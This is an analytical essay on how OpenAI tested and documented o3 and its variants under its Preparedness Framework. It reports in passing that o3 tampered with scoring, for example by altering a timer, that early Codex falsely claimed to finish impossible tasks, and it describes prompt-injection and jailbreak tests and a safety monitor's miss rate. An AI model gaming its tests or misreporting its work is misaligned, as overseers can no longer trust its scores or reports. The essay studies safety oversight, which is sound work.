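# How OpenAI documented the variants of o3, including codex-1 and o3-pro

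## OpenAI o3, its variants and the documents about them

OpenAI o3 is a large language model that reasons at length before it answers. OpenAI released it on 16 April 2025 alongside a smaller model, o4-mini, and by mid-July had released several more products in the same line. It published safety information about nearly all of them, in varying detail. ChatGPT agent, released in July, got a full report. The coding model codex-1 and o3 Operator, an agent that operates a web browser, got short supplements to the o3 report. For o3-pro, which spends more computing on each question, OpenAI published a single sentence referring readers to the o3 report, on the grounds that the two products share an underlying model.

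The difference matters because some of OpenAI's tests check whether a model could contribute to very serious harms, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon. A supplement or a cross-reference relies on tests that OpenAI ran on a somewhat different system from the one it then released. Whether that is good enough depends on what changed and on how far the earlier results were from a worrying level.

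### How o3 works and how a variant can differ from it

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed while the model answers questions. OpenAI trained o3's weights with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever led to the attempts that scored well. In the *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card*, OpenAI (2025) describes models that produce a long internal "chain of thought", try different strategies and learn to recognise their mistakes. While reasoning, they can also use tools to search the web, run Python code, or crop an image to examine part of it.

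Such a model's abilities therefore depend on its weights, how long it reasons, and the tools and access it has while reasoning. A variant is a release that changes one or more of these in a model OpenAI has already documented. OpenAI can change the weights by training the model further, as it did for codex-1 with more reinforcement learning on programming tasks. It can add tools or widen access, such as by providing a browser, a terminal (a window for typing commands to a computer) or an open internet connection. Or it can keep the weights the same and use more computing power for each answer, which researchers call test-time compute. Releases often combine these changes; o3 Operator, for example, has both a browser and some extra safety training.

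Product names are a poor guide to which of these has happened. When OpenAI cut the price of o3 in June 2025, Ted Sanders, a research manager there, explained that the weights had not changed. In the same comment, which the software developer Willison (2025) reposted on his blog, Sanders added that OpenAI would give any changed model a new name in its API (the interface through which developers build on the models), with one explicit exception, chatgpt-4o-latest. That same week, OpenAI released o3-pro, which it said used the same underlying model as o3 despite the new name. The small coding model codex-mini-latest seems to have been a second exception to the naming rule, because OpenAI had promised when announcing it in *Introducing Codex* (2025) to update the version behind that name regularly.

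Even a minor update can change a model's behaviour in unintended ways. In early June 2025 OpenAI deployed a new snapshot of o4-mini, under the same name, to improve the length of its responses. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, it withdrew the snapshot in less than a week because automated monitoring had detected an increase in content flags. The notes give no figures, and an increase in flags doesn't prove that harmful answers increased.

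### System cards, addenda and the Preparedness Framework

A system card is OpenAI's public report on a release. It describes the safety tests OpenAI ran, the risks it found and the safeguards it put in place. An addendum is a shorter report that OpenAI attaches to an existing card to describe how a variant differs.

The Preparedness Framework underlies both. It is OpenAI's policy for testing models for capabilities that could cause severe harm, defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. OpenAI announced version 2 on 15 April 2025, one day before it released o3. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists three areas of capability that OpenAI measures, called Tracked Categories: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (the ability to speed up AI research itself). Each has a High threshold, the level at which a model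 would significantly increase an existing risk of severe harm. If a model reaches High, OpenAI must have safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk before it deploys the model. A higher threshold, Critical, also requires safeguards during development.

The Safety Advisory Group (SAG), an internal group of OpenAI leaders from across the company, judges the results. It oversees the Framework and recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject its recommendations, and a committee of the board provides oversight. OpenAI must make these measurements for each "covered deployment", so what it had to measure for the o3 variants depends largely on what that term covers.

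OpenAI wrote that it was rewriting the Framework partly because advances in reasoning could produce new capabilities with less training than before. It could therefore release better models more often, and it needed evaluations that could keep up. If that is right, the amount of extra training in a variant is weak evidence of how much its capabilities have changed.

### The releases in order

OpenAI published a system card for one variant of o3 before it released o3 itself. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, previewed o3 on 20 December 2024, according to the technology publisher TechTarget, but general release took another four months. In between, OpenAI launched deep research, an agent that carries out long investigations on the web. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) identifies the agent's model as an early version of o3 optimised for browsing. OpenAI tested the model under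 the older Framework, which graded models from Low to Critical in four categories. It rated the model Medium in all four, the highest grade at which that Framework allowed deployment.

After April, the o3 card became the reference point. OpenAI's *Addendum to o3 and o4-mini system card* (2025), on the Codex coding agent, came a month later. A week after that, OpenAI (2025) issued a second addendum, on o3 Operator. The card's web page links only to these two addenda.

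| Date (2025) | Release | What changed | Safety document |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Deep research | Early o3, trained further for web browsing | Full system card, dated 25 February, under the older Framework |
| 16 April | o3 and o4-mini | The base models | Full system card, the first under version 2 |
| 16 May | codex-1 | o3 with further reinforcement learning on coding; works in a cloud container, with no internet access at launch | Addendum to the o3 card |
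| 16 May | codex-mini-latest | A version of o4-mini for coding from a terminal | No document of its own named at launch |
| 23 May | o3 Operator | o3 with extra safety training and a browser it controls by cursor and keyboard | Addendum to the o3 card |
| 10 June | o3-pro | More computing per answer; "same underlying model" | One sentence in the release notes, pointing to the o3 card |
| 17 July | ChatGPT agent | Web research, a browser and a terminal in one agent | Full system card |

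The documentation of codex-mini-latest is a little unclear. OpenAI announced it in the same post as codex-1 and called it a smaller version of that model. The post refers to the Codex addendum, but the addendum does not mention codex-mini-latest and reports test results only for codex-1. The smaller model is based on o4-mini, which did go through the April evaluations.

OpenAI continued to publish addenda after the o3 family. When it replaced codex-1 in September 2025 with a coding version of its next flagship, GPT‑5, it documented the new model in *Addendum to GPT‑5 system card* (2025). In May 2026, OpenAI scheduled o3's retirement from ChatGPT for 26 August, with no change to the API.

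### What OpenAI found when it tested o3

The April card is the evidence on which the later, shorter documents lean. The SAG determined that neither o3 nor o4-mini reached the High threshold in any of the three categories. OpenAI has edited the card since: it corrected one set of coding results in July 2025 and added a section on the models' chains of thought in April 2026. (The online copy, OpenAI (2024) by its label, carries a publication date of 1 March 2024, which must be a mistake. The original PDF has the date 16 April 2025.)

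OpenAI ran its evaluations during training and on intermediate versions, then ran a final automated sweep on the versions it intended to launch. For some tests it also prepared "helpful-only" models, trained to comply with requests, so that refusals would not hide an ability. It cautioned that all the scores were lower bounds, because more prompting, further fine-tuning, longer runs or different scaffolding (the software around a model that gives it tools or repeated attempts) could bring out more ability than its testers had seen. This caveat is awkward for the variants, because codex-1 is roughly o3 with further training and o3-pro is roughly o3 run for longer.

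The models came closest to the High threshold in biology. A model is High in this category if it gives a "novice", someone with only a basic technical background, meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI found that o3 and o4-mini could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat, but considered the risk limited because such experts already know so much. It also repeated a warning from the deep research card that several biology evaluations suggested its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices. It expected models to cross the threshold "in the near future".

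The scores behind that judgement are mixed:

- On 108 questions about faulty laboratory protocols, OpenAI compared the models with 19 PhD scientists. The median scientist scored 42% and the scientists' consensus answers 54%. Only the helpful-only o3 with web browsing beat the median, and no model reached the consensus.
- A test of tacit knowledge, the kind that people normally pick up only by doing the work, put the 80th-percentile PhD expert at 63% and the expert consensus at 80%. o3 and o4-mini passed 63%. Neither passed 80%.
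- All the models scored above the human average of 40% on 350 virology troubleshooting questions. So did the older GPT-4o, which makes this test a poor way of telling dangerous models from safe ones.
- On long written questions covering the five stages of making a biological threat, the helpful-only models scored above 20% at every stage. The launch versions refused all the operational planning steps.

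OpenAI set these numbers beside human baselines but gave no score that would count as High, so it is hard to tell how far the models were from the threshold. The SAG's determination was therefore a judgement on the results as a whole, and one can safely take from the card only OpenAI's own description of the models as close. The effect of browsing deserves more attention than the card gives it. On the tacit-knowledge test, whose questions had never been public, browsing gave the launch version of o3 a 7% uplift. Access to a tool was thus enough to raise a measured score in biology, the category where the models were closest to the threshold.

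o3 appears to be further below the High threshold in cybersecurity, which requires a model to automate either complete attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice. OpenAI tested it on more than 100 "capture the flag" challenges, in which the solver must break into a system to retrieve a hidden string. With 12 attempts at each, o3 solved 89% of those at high-school level, 68% at college level and 59% at professional level, well ahead of OpenAI's earlier reasoning models. It did much worse on whole operations. OpenAI built two simulated networks, one modelled on a small online retailer and one deliberately simpler, and no model completed either unaided or with a rough plan as a hint. o3 and o4-mini succeeded only after the testers supplied part of the attack code. In separate challenges run by an outside firm, Pattern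 Labs, o3 solved 16 of 19 easy ones, 7 of 13 medium ones and none of the 4 hard ones. The firm concluded that o3 would give only limited help to a moderately skilled attacker.

For AI self-improvement, High means an effect equal to giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. o3 did well on tightly specified programming. Its helpful-only version resolved 71% of the real software issues in SWE-bench Verified, the best result OpenAI had seen. It scored 44% on reproducing code changes made by OpenAI's own staff. On PaperBench, where a model must replicate recent AI research papers from scratch, o3 scored 18%, a few points below the older o1. OpenAI put most weight on this gap between tightly specified and open-ended tasks, and reasoned that the models lacked what a High rating would require.

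METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous autonomy, also had 15 days to test earlier versions of o3 before its release. It estimated that o3 could succeed half the time on tasks of about an hour and a half. METR caught the model cheating in roughly 1% of all attempts. In one exercise that asked for faster code, o3 tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 runs, for example by altering the timer. METR did not think o3 posed significant catastrophic risks, but it argued that tests on a finished model can support only limited assurances. It said developers should also test during training and account for known gaps in elicitation, the effort to draw out the most a model can do.

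Because OpenAI rated o3 below High, the Framework did not require it to produce a Safeguards Report, an internal case that its protections were adequate. OpenAI still added protections, mainly a monitor that reads conversations for biological and chemical risk and can block a response. OpenAI tested the monitor on 309 unsafe conversations that testers had flagged over about a thousand hours, and it missed 4. The test did not cover attackers who change tactics after a block, for whom OpenAI relied on human monitoring. A variant that takes over o3's rating does not require a Safeguards Report either, so if the rating is wrong for that variant, OpenAI would also skip the step where it would have had to show that its protections were adequate.

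## Which releases the Preparedness Framework covers

Whether OpenAI has to measure a variant before deploying it depends mostly on one sentence in section 3.2 of version 2, which applies the Framework to any new or updated deployment with "a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold", unless an existing Safeguards Report addresses the risks that come with that threshold. This rule does not depend on whether OpenAI calls the release a new model or whether its weights are new.

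The exception for existing Safeguards Reports saves OpenAI from repeating work. If OpenAI has rated a model High in biology and shown in a Safeguards Report that the model's protections are adequate, it can rely on that report for a related model with similar abilities and the same protections. The exception can't have saved much work for the o3 family, though, since OpenAI did not have to write such a report for o3. Coverage of an o3 variant therefore depended on whether the variant had a plausible chance of reaching High.

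OpenAI does not specify how likely a "plausible" chance must be. On biology, the o3 card described models on the cusp of meaningfully helping novices, and OpenAI later wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that its models were approaching the High threshold in June 2025, the month it released o3-pro. Given both statements, it seems difficult to argue that a stronger variant of o3 had no plausible chance of crossing that threshold. The case is weaker for cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, where o3 was further from the thresholds.

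Six months later OpenAI adopted a working assumption that largely settles the matter for cybersecurity. In *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance*, it wrote that it was planning and evaluating "as though each new model could reach 'High'" in that category. Axios covered the statement on 10 December in *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). OpenAI's reason was a jump in capture-the-flag scores, from 27% for GPT‑5 in August 2025 to 76% for GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max in November. Given this assumption, OpenAI could hardly deny that a new model has a plausible chance of reaching High, but it didn't say whether a variant counts as a "new model".

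### The four examples and the footnote

OpenAI follows the rule with four examples of covered deployments. A release that fits none of them can still fall under the general rule.

The simplest case the Preparedness Framework covers is a frontier model that OpenAI plans to deploy externally, such as o1 or o3. OpenAI has to test these models regardless of how likely they are to reach a threshold. However, OpenAI never defines "frontier model", so a release can fall outside this group because OpenAI describes it differently.

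OpenAI also includes any agentic system that substantially advances the capability frontier, even if only its own staff use it. An agentic system is a model together with the tools it uses to carry out tasks by itself, so adding a browser or a terminal could bring a release under the Framework even if the model's weights stay the same. But OpenAI measures the advance against the frontier, so an agent far more capable than its underlying model could still fall outside this example if another system was already as good.

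The example about deployment conditions covers significant changes in how OpenAI deploys a model it has already assessed, such as letting customers fine-tune it, publishing its weights or adding major features. A change counts if it means that the existing Capabilities Report (the internal write-up of test results that goes to the SAG) or Safeguards Report no longer reasonably applies. This example is probably the closest fit for a variant that shares its weights with an earlier release. It is also the hardest for an outsider to apply, because both reports are internal and it is difficult to judge whether the results still hold without seeing exactly what OpenAI tested.

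Finally, OpenAI includes incremental updates and distilled models (small models trained to imitate larger ones), but only if they show "unexpectedly significant increases in capability". Taken literally, this is circular, because OpenAI has to test an update only if its capability has jumped, which it would normally learn by testing. OpenAI could easily avoid this by running the automated tests on every update and then deciding whether to do more. It wrote that it wanted automated tests that could keep up with more frequent releases, so the extra work should be modest. But in version 2 it doesn't commit to running them on an update that it considers outside the rule.

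However, under footnote 6, which is attached to this last example, models that OpenAI distils, fine-tunes or quantizes from a model already found to be below High will "ordinarily not require additional safety measures" unless there is reason to believe that capability has increased significantly. (Quantizing means storing the weights less precisely to make the model cheaper to run.) The footnote is the most natural support in the Framework for giving codex-1 lighter treatment, if one accepts that further reinforcement learning is a kind of fine-tuning.

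The footnote exempts less than it might seem to. It does not apply to descendants of a model at High or above. "Safety measures" is also vague, since it could mean safeguards only, or both safeguards and tests. The narrower reading, safeguards only, fits the text as a whole better. OpenAI uses "measure" and "evaluate" for testing and "safeguards" for protections, and a footnote that excused it from testing would remove the most obvious source of a "reason to believe". But OpenAI could reasonably reply that it attached the footnote to a sentence about which releases the Framework covers, and that testing is the first thing the Framework requires of a covered release.

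When coverage is ambiguous, the SAG makes the final determination. Version 2 doesn't require product teams to bring doubtful releases to the SAG, so a team that sees no ambiguity may never ask. The SAG is also not very independent, because OpenAI's leadership appoints its members for one-year terms, appoints its chair, and can make decisions without its participation. OpenAI promises to document the SAG's decisions and reasoning, and any employee can report a suspected breach of the policy. If the SAG rules that a variant is not covered, the company should therefore have an internal record of the ruling, but OpenAI doesn't promise to tell anyone outside.

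The rule also covers only the three Tracked Categories. In version 2 OpenAI dropped persuasion, which the earlier Framework had tracked. A version of o3 that was no better at biology, hacking or AI research would therefore not be a covered deployment, however much more persuasive it was. OpenAI said that persuasion risks did not fit its definition of severe harm and often needed a response from society as a whole, and that it would handle them through its usage policies and investigations of misuse. Zvi Mowshowitz disagreed in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a review on his newsletter. He accepted that society has to deal with many persuasion risks, but pointed out that OpenAI's old Critical threshold described a model able to convince almost anyone to act against their own interests, which he argued no such response could handle. He also argued that a company should track risks long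 before they become problems.

### Testing, deciding and publishing

OpenAI has a duty to test the releases that the Preparedness Framework covers. It sets out its duty to publish separately, and that duty applies to a different kind of release.

| Duty | What triggers it | Who acts | What it produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluate (section 3.3) | A covered deployment | OpenAI's testers | Automated test results in an internal Capabilities Report |
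| Decide (section 3.3 and Appendix B) | The Capabilities Report | The SAG assesses and recommends; OpenAI's leadership decides | A finding on each threshold and a decision on whether to deploy |
| Publish (section 5.2) | A "major deployment" | OpenAI | A public account of the tests and the reasons for deploying |

OpenAI runs automated tests, which it calls Scalable Evaluations, on every covered model. For each test, it sets an "indicative threshold" in advance, a score suggesting that the model may have reached High or Critical. The SAG's main options are then to find that the model has crossed a capability threshold, find that it hasn't, or ask for a "deep dive", such as expert red-teaming (deliberate attempts to draw out harmful behaviour) or a laboratory study. The scores alone don't determine the finding, because the SAG also considers factors such as how sound the tests were. If OpenAI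 followed this procedure for o3, it had indicative thresholds for at least the automated tests and left them out of the system card.

The SAG's recommendations then go to OpenAI's chief executive or a designee, who makes the final decision and can accept any remaining risk. OpenAI's board may reverse that decision.

In section 5.2, OpenAI promises to publish information about its results for "major deployments". This should include the scope of testing, the evaluations for each Tracked Category and the reasoning behind the decision to deploy. If a model is beyond High, OpenAI must also describe its safeguards. It can redact or summarise this information to protect safety or intellectual property. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the post announcing version 2, OpenAI made what sounds like the same promise in different words, saying it would continue to publish its findings "with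 each frontier model release".

OpenAI doesn't define "major deployment" or "frontier model release", and the two terms may cover different releases. A widely used product built on an old model might be only a major deployment, and a powerful model offered to a few customers might be only a frontier model release. Neither term matches "covered deployment" either, so OpenAI can test a release as the Framework requires, decide that it isn't major, and publish nothing.

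The announcement lists GPT‑4o, o1, Operator, o3‑mini, deep research and GPT‑4.5 as instances of past practice. Operator and deep research are agents, and deep research was a variant of o3, so in April 2025 OpenAI apparently counted a variant among its frontier model releases. It would be hard to argue from this list that a release falls outside the promise merely because it is a variant.

GPT‑4.1, which OpenAI released in the same week as version 2, is an awkward precedent. According to press reports at the time, OpenAI said that GPT‑4.1 was not a frontier model and would not get a separate system card. The list in the announcement omits GPT‑4.1, which is consistent with the reports but is weak evidence because the model was so new. If the reports are accurate, OpenAI used an undefined term, "frontier model", to decide whether it had to publish a system card. That explanation would fit the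 wording of the announcement, but it would not establish whether GPT‑4.1 was a major deployment under section 5.2. It also would not by itself excuse OpenAI from testing the model, because frontier models are only one of the four examples in section 3.2.

Version 2 does not commit OpenAI to publishing its Capabilities and Safeguards Reports with each new model launch. The reports go to the SAG, and the public gets information about the results. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* nevertheless reported that OpenAI planned to release the reports publicly alongside each launch. The Decoder also noted reports that OpenAI had shortened its safety reviews considerably since GPT‑4. Johannes Heidecke, whom it described as OpenAI's chief of preparedness, replied that automation had helped the company strike "a good balance". He may be right about speed,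 but his reply doesn't address which releases OpenAI tests.

The lack of a system card is weak evidence that OpenAI skipped its tests, and a cross-reference like the one for o3-pro is weak evidence that it ran them.

### How hard the tests have to push

A release can rely on an earlier report only if the earlier tests were demanding enough to cover what the release can do. Under Section 3.1, OpenAI aims to approximate the full capability an attacker could extract from the version it plans to deploy. It therefore tests at the highest-capability system settings, with the best scaffolds available at the time, on a version of the model that almost never refuses for safety reasons. Testing should also reflect the access users will have. If OpenAI intends to release the weights, for example, it should fine-tune the model as an attacker might.

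This standard is demanding, and if OpenAI fully met it, one round of testing could cover many later variants. For example, a variant that only adds a better scaffold might be no more capable than the model was in OpenAI's tests. But the standard is tied to a date and a product. The best scaffold in April 2025 was no longer the best in July, and OpenAI may offer a higher setting two months later than any on the version it had planned to deploy.

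OpenAI recognises part of this. It treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what may emerge in real use, says that it takes the uncertainty into account, and promises to watch for new techniques and reassess its evaluations "as needed". It gives no schedule for reassessment and no figure for how much to add to a score. (For a model that deliberately underperforms in tests, which researchers call sandbagging, OpenAI suggests that it might use a conservative upper bound on the results instead.)

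If test scores are read as lower bounds on a model's ability, a modest underestimate can make a rating wrong when the score is just below a threshold, but not when it is far below. The April tests of o3 were therefore a stronger basis for rating later releases on AI self-improvement, where o3 scored further below the threshold, than on biology.

### Two invented cases

Suppose OpenAI makes a quantized copy of a model that it has rated below High in every category, and sells the copy at a lower price with the same tools and usage limits. Footnote 6 applies directly. Quantization stores a model's weights less precisely, which tends to make the model slightly less accurate, and there is no particular reason to expect it to become better at anything dangerous. OpenAI could justifiably deploy the copy without a new Capabilities Report.

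One could object that a cheaper model is more useful to an attacker. At a tenth of the price, the same budget buys ten times as many attempts, and models often succeed at tasks they failed at first. I expect OpenAI would answer that its thresholds are based on a model's capabilities, not its price.

That answer is only partly satisfying, because OpenAI already allows multiple attempts when it measures ability. It gave o3 12 attempts at each hacking challenge.

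If the original model was High, footnote 6 no longer applies, and the framework covers the quantized copy unless the existing Safeguards Report addresses the copy's risks. Monitoring would presumably work as before, but refusals might not, because quantizing changes the weights that produce them. OpenAI would have to check them before relying on the old report.

OpenAI names the release of a model's weights as an example of a change that can trigger coverage, even though publishing the weights doesn't change the model's capability. Anyone who downloads the weights can train away the refusals, fine-tune the model on specialist material and run it without monitoring. Under section 3.1, the tests for such a release should include fine-tuning. If a model below High had been tested without fine-tuning, its Capabilities Report would no longer reasonably apply, and OpenAI would have to test again.

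The framework fairly clearly covers open-weight releases, but OpenAI still has to judge how skilled and well funded an attacker to imitate, and how much fine-tuning is enough. It also has to allow for later improvements in technique, because it can't recall weights once people have copied them. Publishing the weights of a model at the High capability level would also remove two protections that a Safeguards Report can rely on, monitoring how people use the model and controlling who gets access.

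### What the 2023 version required

OpenAI's earlier triggers were in some ways stricter. In the first version of the policy, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), OpenAI planned to run its evaluations before, during and after training, as often as needed to catch "any non-trivial capability change". That included whenever "effective compute" more than doubled or there was a major algorithmic breakthrough. Effective compute usually means the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in how efficiently the methods use it.

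One advantage of the twofold trigger was that staff could check it without first judging how dangerous a model might be. But it would have been a poor guide to the o3 variants, because a browser or a terminal adds no training compute and a short run of further training might add little. The broader phrase about non-trivial changes would have covered more, since it did not require the model to be near a threshold.

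In 2023, OpenAI also planned to test versions fine-tuned for the particular misuse in question, as a "worst known case". Version 2 mentions fine-tuning as a step to take if OpenAI will release the weights. Its log of twelve key changes lists neither the removal of the compute trigger nor the narrower mention of fine-tuning.

There is a reasonable case for replacing the fixed multiple of training compute with a test of plausible danger. OpenAI argued in 2025 that new capabilities can come from reasoning methods that need less training, in which case a fixed multiple makes less sense. The new test directs effort to the releases that matter. However, OpenAI now has to judge whether there is a plausible danger before it tests, when it knows least about the release.

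### The rewrite announced in August 2026

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI said it would change the Framework in response to two events. During testing, an unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had also found that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capabilities in Astra, another model then in development.

Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* and The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) both described a rewrite. OpenAI used milder wording in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), saying that it would "evolve" the Framework to bring its safeguards together across training and deployment, and that it intended to involve external organizations. It did not mention the coverage rule. The Next Web added that OpenAI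 had dissolved its preparedness team in July, which the company described as streamlining.

OpenAI does not appear to have published a new version of the Preparedness Framework by the end of November 2026, although it said in version 2 that it expected to update the Framework before any of its models reached Critical. *Path to Astra*, in which OpenAI designated Astra as Critical on 1 September, links to the April 2025 version. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), dated 17 November, still assesses models in version 2's three Tracked Categories, and extracts in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* show OpenAI using the High and Critical thresholds as before. Section 3.2 therefore probably remains in force as written in 2025.

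OpenAI wrote the *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how it meets new legal requirements. It does not replace the Preparedness Framework.

OpenAI has added requirements that apply well before deployment. Under version 2, it would test a model during development only if its forecasts suggested a severe risk at that stage. In August it began requiring monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools on models at least as capable as Sol, an existing OpenAI model. In September it argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, and said it was working on a framework to codify the practice. By November it required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, or from internal use to release, according to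 *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The SAG "may" review these decisions.

When OpenAI makes a variant by further training, these rules could apply to it earlier than section 3.2 would, because they cover the training itself. They help less when OpenAI makes a variant by adding a tool or more computing power to a model it has already released, unless OpenAI treats the variant as a new deployment that needs its own review.

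In practice OpenAI has also documented some small updates separately. On 7 October 2026 it published *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a safety document for an update to two existing models, with sections on jailbreaks, hallucinations and obedience to restrictions. OpenAI gave o3-pro only a single sentence, but one longer document doesn't show that it regularly covers small updates in this much detail.

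OpenAI's latest proposal, published on 30 November in *People must remain in control of the future*, is to base industry-wide thresholds on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other evaluations. The other evaluations would matter most for variants, because a model's perplexity on a fixed text stays the same when OpenAI gives it a browser or lets it reason for longer.

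## codex-1 and the claim that further training left capability unchanged

codex-1 is the model behind the first version of Codex, the coding agent that OpenAI launched on 16 May 2025. To make it, OpenAI took o3 and continued its reinforcement learning on real programming tasks in a variety of software environments. OpenAI wanted the model to write code in the style of a human developer, follow instructions exactly, and keep running a project's tests until they passed. A user gives Codex a job, such as fixing a bug, and the model works on it alone in a cloud container, typically for between 1 and 30 minutes. At launch it had no internet access while it worked, though OpenAI let users turn this on from 3 June.

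The extra training changed the weights, so OpenAI couldn't say codex-1 was the same model as o3. The company argued instead that the training had not substantially changed the model's capabilities in the areas OpenAI tracks under its Preparedness Framework. This argument takes up a few sentences at the end of an eight-page addendum. Most of the addendum covers codex-1's behavior, which OpenAI tested directly.

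### How codex-1 behaved in OpenAI's tests

The addendum contains six sets of results, and OpenAI gave o3's scores for two of them.

| Test | What the score measures | codex-1 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard refusals, 13 categories | Share of answers to prohibited requests that were not unsafe | 0.96 to 1 | o3: 0.98 to 1 |
| StrongReject | Safety of answers to prompts designed to get around refusals | 0.98 | o3: 0.97 |
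| Malware, synthetic set | Share of malware tasks refused, on a large machine-generated set | 0.97 | None |
| Malware, "golden set" | The same, on cases written by OpenAI's policy experts | 0.98 | None |
| Prompt injection | Share of planted instructions ignored during coding | 0.98 | None |
| Impossible tasks | Share of cases where the agent correctly reported that it couldn't finish | 0.85 | 0.15 before training |

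On the standard refusal test, codex-1 matched o3 in seven categories and scored lower in six. The largest gap was four points, on requests for semi-restricted personal data. These scores are not enough to show that the coding training weakened o3's refusals, because o3 had a perfect score in four of the six categories, where codex-1 could only match it or do worse, and OpenAI gave no sample sizes. The test was also easy, and by September 2025 OpenAI was calling it "relatively saturated" and had moved to harder conversations modelled on real use. o3 scored 0.677 for threatening hate speech on the harder set, compared with a perfect 1 on the old one.

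StrongReject is an academic benchmark of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a model into answering requests it should refuse. OpenAI's metric counts only the 10% of jailbreak techniques that work best against each prompt. The one-point difference between the models is too small to mean much.

The other tests address risks specific to Codex. For malware, OpenAI generated a range of prompts, code snippets and environments and trained codex-1 to refuse the dangerous ones. It also wanted the model to accept legitimate work that uses similar techniques, such as programming the core of an operating system, but it published no score for this. A model that refused everything would get full marks on both malware tests. More importantly for preparedness, the tests measure whether codex-1 is willing to write malware, not whether it would write better malware than o3 if someone got past the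 refusals.

A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in material the model reads, such as a file in the user's project. OpenAI tested codex-1 with injections meant, for example, to make it abandon its task or print "HACKED!" at the end. codex-1 ignored 98% of them, but OpenAI relied at least as much on the container. An agent with no internet connection can't send a user's code to an attacker even if an injection succeeds.

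The biggest change was in how honestly the model reported failure. In early testing, when OpenAI gave Codex an extremely difficult or impossible job, such as editing code that didn't exist, the agent often claimed to have done it. OpenAI then built environments with missing files and other faults, and used reinforcement learning to penalise the model for reporting results that didn't match its actions and reward it for acknowledging what was missing. The share of correct admissions rose from 15% to 85% on synthetic cases.

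This was a change in behaviour, so it does not contradict OpenAI's claim about capability. But it shows how much a developer can change a targeted trait through further reinforcement learning. The description of codex-1 as "a version of o3" is therefore weak evidence, on its own, that the two models are alike in any particular respect.

### OpenAI's argument about severe risks

In the addendum's section on preparedness, OpenAI argued roughly as follows:

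1. OpenAI had already assessed o3's frontier capabilities in the April system card.
2. The additional training data for codex-1 emphasised human-like coding style and safety.
3. codex-1 performed similarly to the o3 announced in December 2024, for example on SWE-bench, a test of software repair.
4. The training therefore did not substantially change the model's "frontier capability profile".

OpenAI then reported that its Safety Advisory Group had found that codex-1 did not reach High in any Tracked Category. It didn't describe the group's evidence or give codex-1's scores on the biology, hacking or AI research tests it had run on o3. OpenAI may have rerun those tests on codex-1, but outsiders can judge the finding only by OpenAI's argument.

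OpenAI had assessed o3, but it had also warned that further fine-tuning could raise the scores, so the April results alone can't establish what codex-1 could do.

The claim about style is harder to accept as written. OpenAI also trained codex-1 to run tests repeatedly until they passed, which is about making code work rather than look human. In the launch post, OpenAI called matching human preferences "a primary goal" of the training, so the training may have had others. OpenAI didn't publish how much of the data or the reward concerned style. Even if it chose the data mainly for style, a model can learn other skills from the same practice. The result of the training is what matters for preparedness, and OpenAI relied on SWE-bench to assess it.

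### The o3 of December 2024 and the o3 of April 2025

OpenAI's wording is a problem even apart from the scores, because OpenAI compared codex-1 with "the original o3 model announced in December 2024", which was not the model it assessed in the April card.

The December model was a preview that OpenAI never released to the public. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that runs a benchmark of abstract visual puzzles, tested both the preview and the released o3. It reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had confirmed the released o3 was a different model, tuned for chat and product use, and that all of its settings used less compute than the preview had. The preview scored 75.7% on the puzzles at the lower of its two compute settings, while the released o3 scored about 53% at medium effort. Some of that gap may exist because OpenAI had trained the preview on many of ARC Prize's public puzzles.

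The preview and the released o3 were much closer in software repair. OpenAI reported 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified for the preview in December and about 70% for the released model.

If OpenAI literally meant the December preview, it would also need to show that the preview and the released o3 were alike in the Tracked Categories, but it never published Preparedness results for the preview. The preview also seems to have been the stronger model on at least one hard reasoning test, so codex-1 could be similar to the preview and still be more capable than the o3 in the April card.

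OpenAI may have used the date to identify o3 without considering the difference between versions. In that case, the natural comparison is with the released model, which OpenAI included in the charts it published at launch.

### What the SWE-bench scores show

In SWE-bench, a model receives a description of a real problem reported in an open-source project and must change the code to fix it. Hidden tests then check the fix. Some of the original tests were unfair; one required the exact wording of a warning that the description never mentioned. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* explains that professional developers screened the tasks to produce a cleaner version.

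DeepLearning.AI, an education company, reported the figures from OpenAI's launch charts in *Your Robot Dev Team*:

| Test | codex-1 | o3 at high effort |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, one try | 72.1% | 69.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, eight tries | 83.8% | 83.6% |
| Software tasks from inside OpenAI | 75% | 70% |

These scores support OpenAI's description of the models as similar. OpenAI left out 23 of the 500 SWE-bench tasks because it couldn't run them on its systems, so a lead of 2.4 points is about 11 tasks out of 477, which could easily be chance. When the models get eight tries at each task, the gap is one task.

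The results after eight tries are better evidence for OpenAI's position than anything in the addendum. They suggest that the extra training made codex-1 a little more likely to get a repair right the first time but did not much widen the range of problems it could solve at all. If the same were true of hacking, the training would have given codex-1 few new skills in that area.

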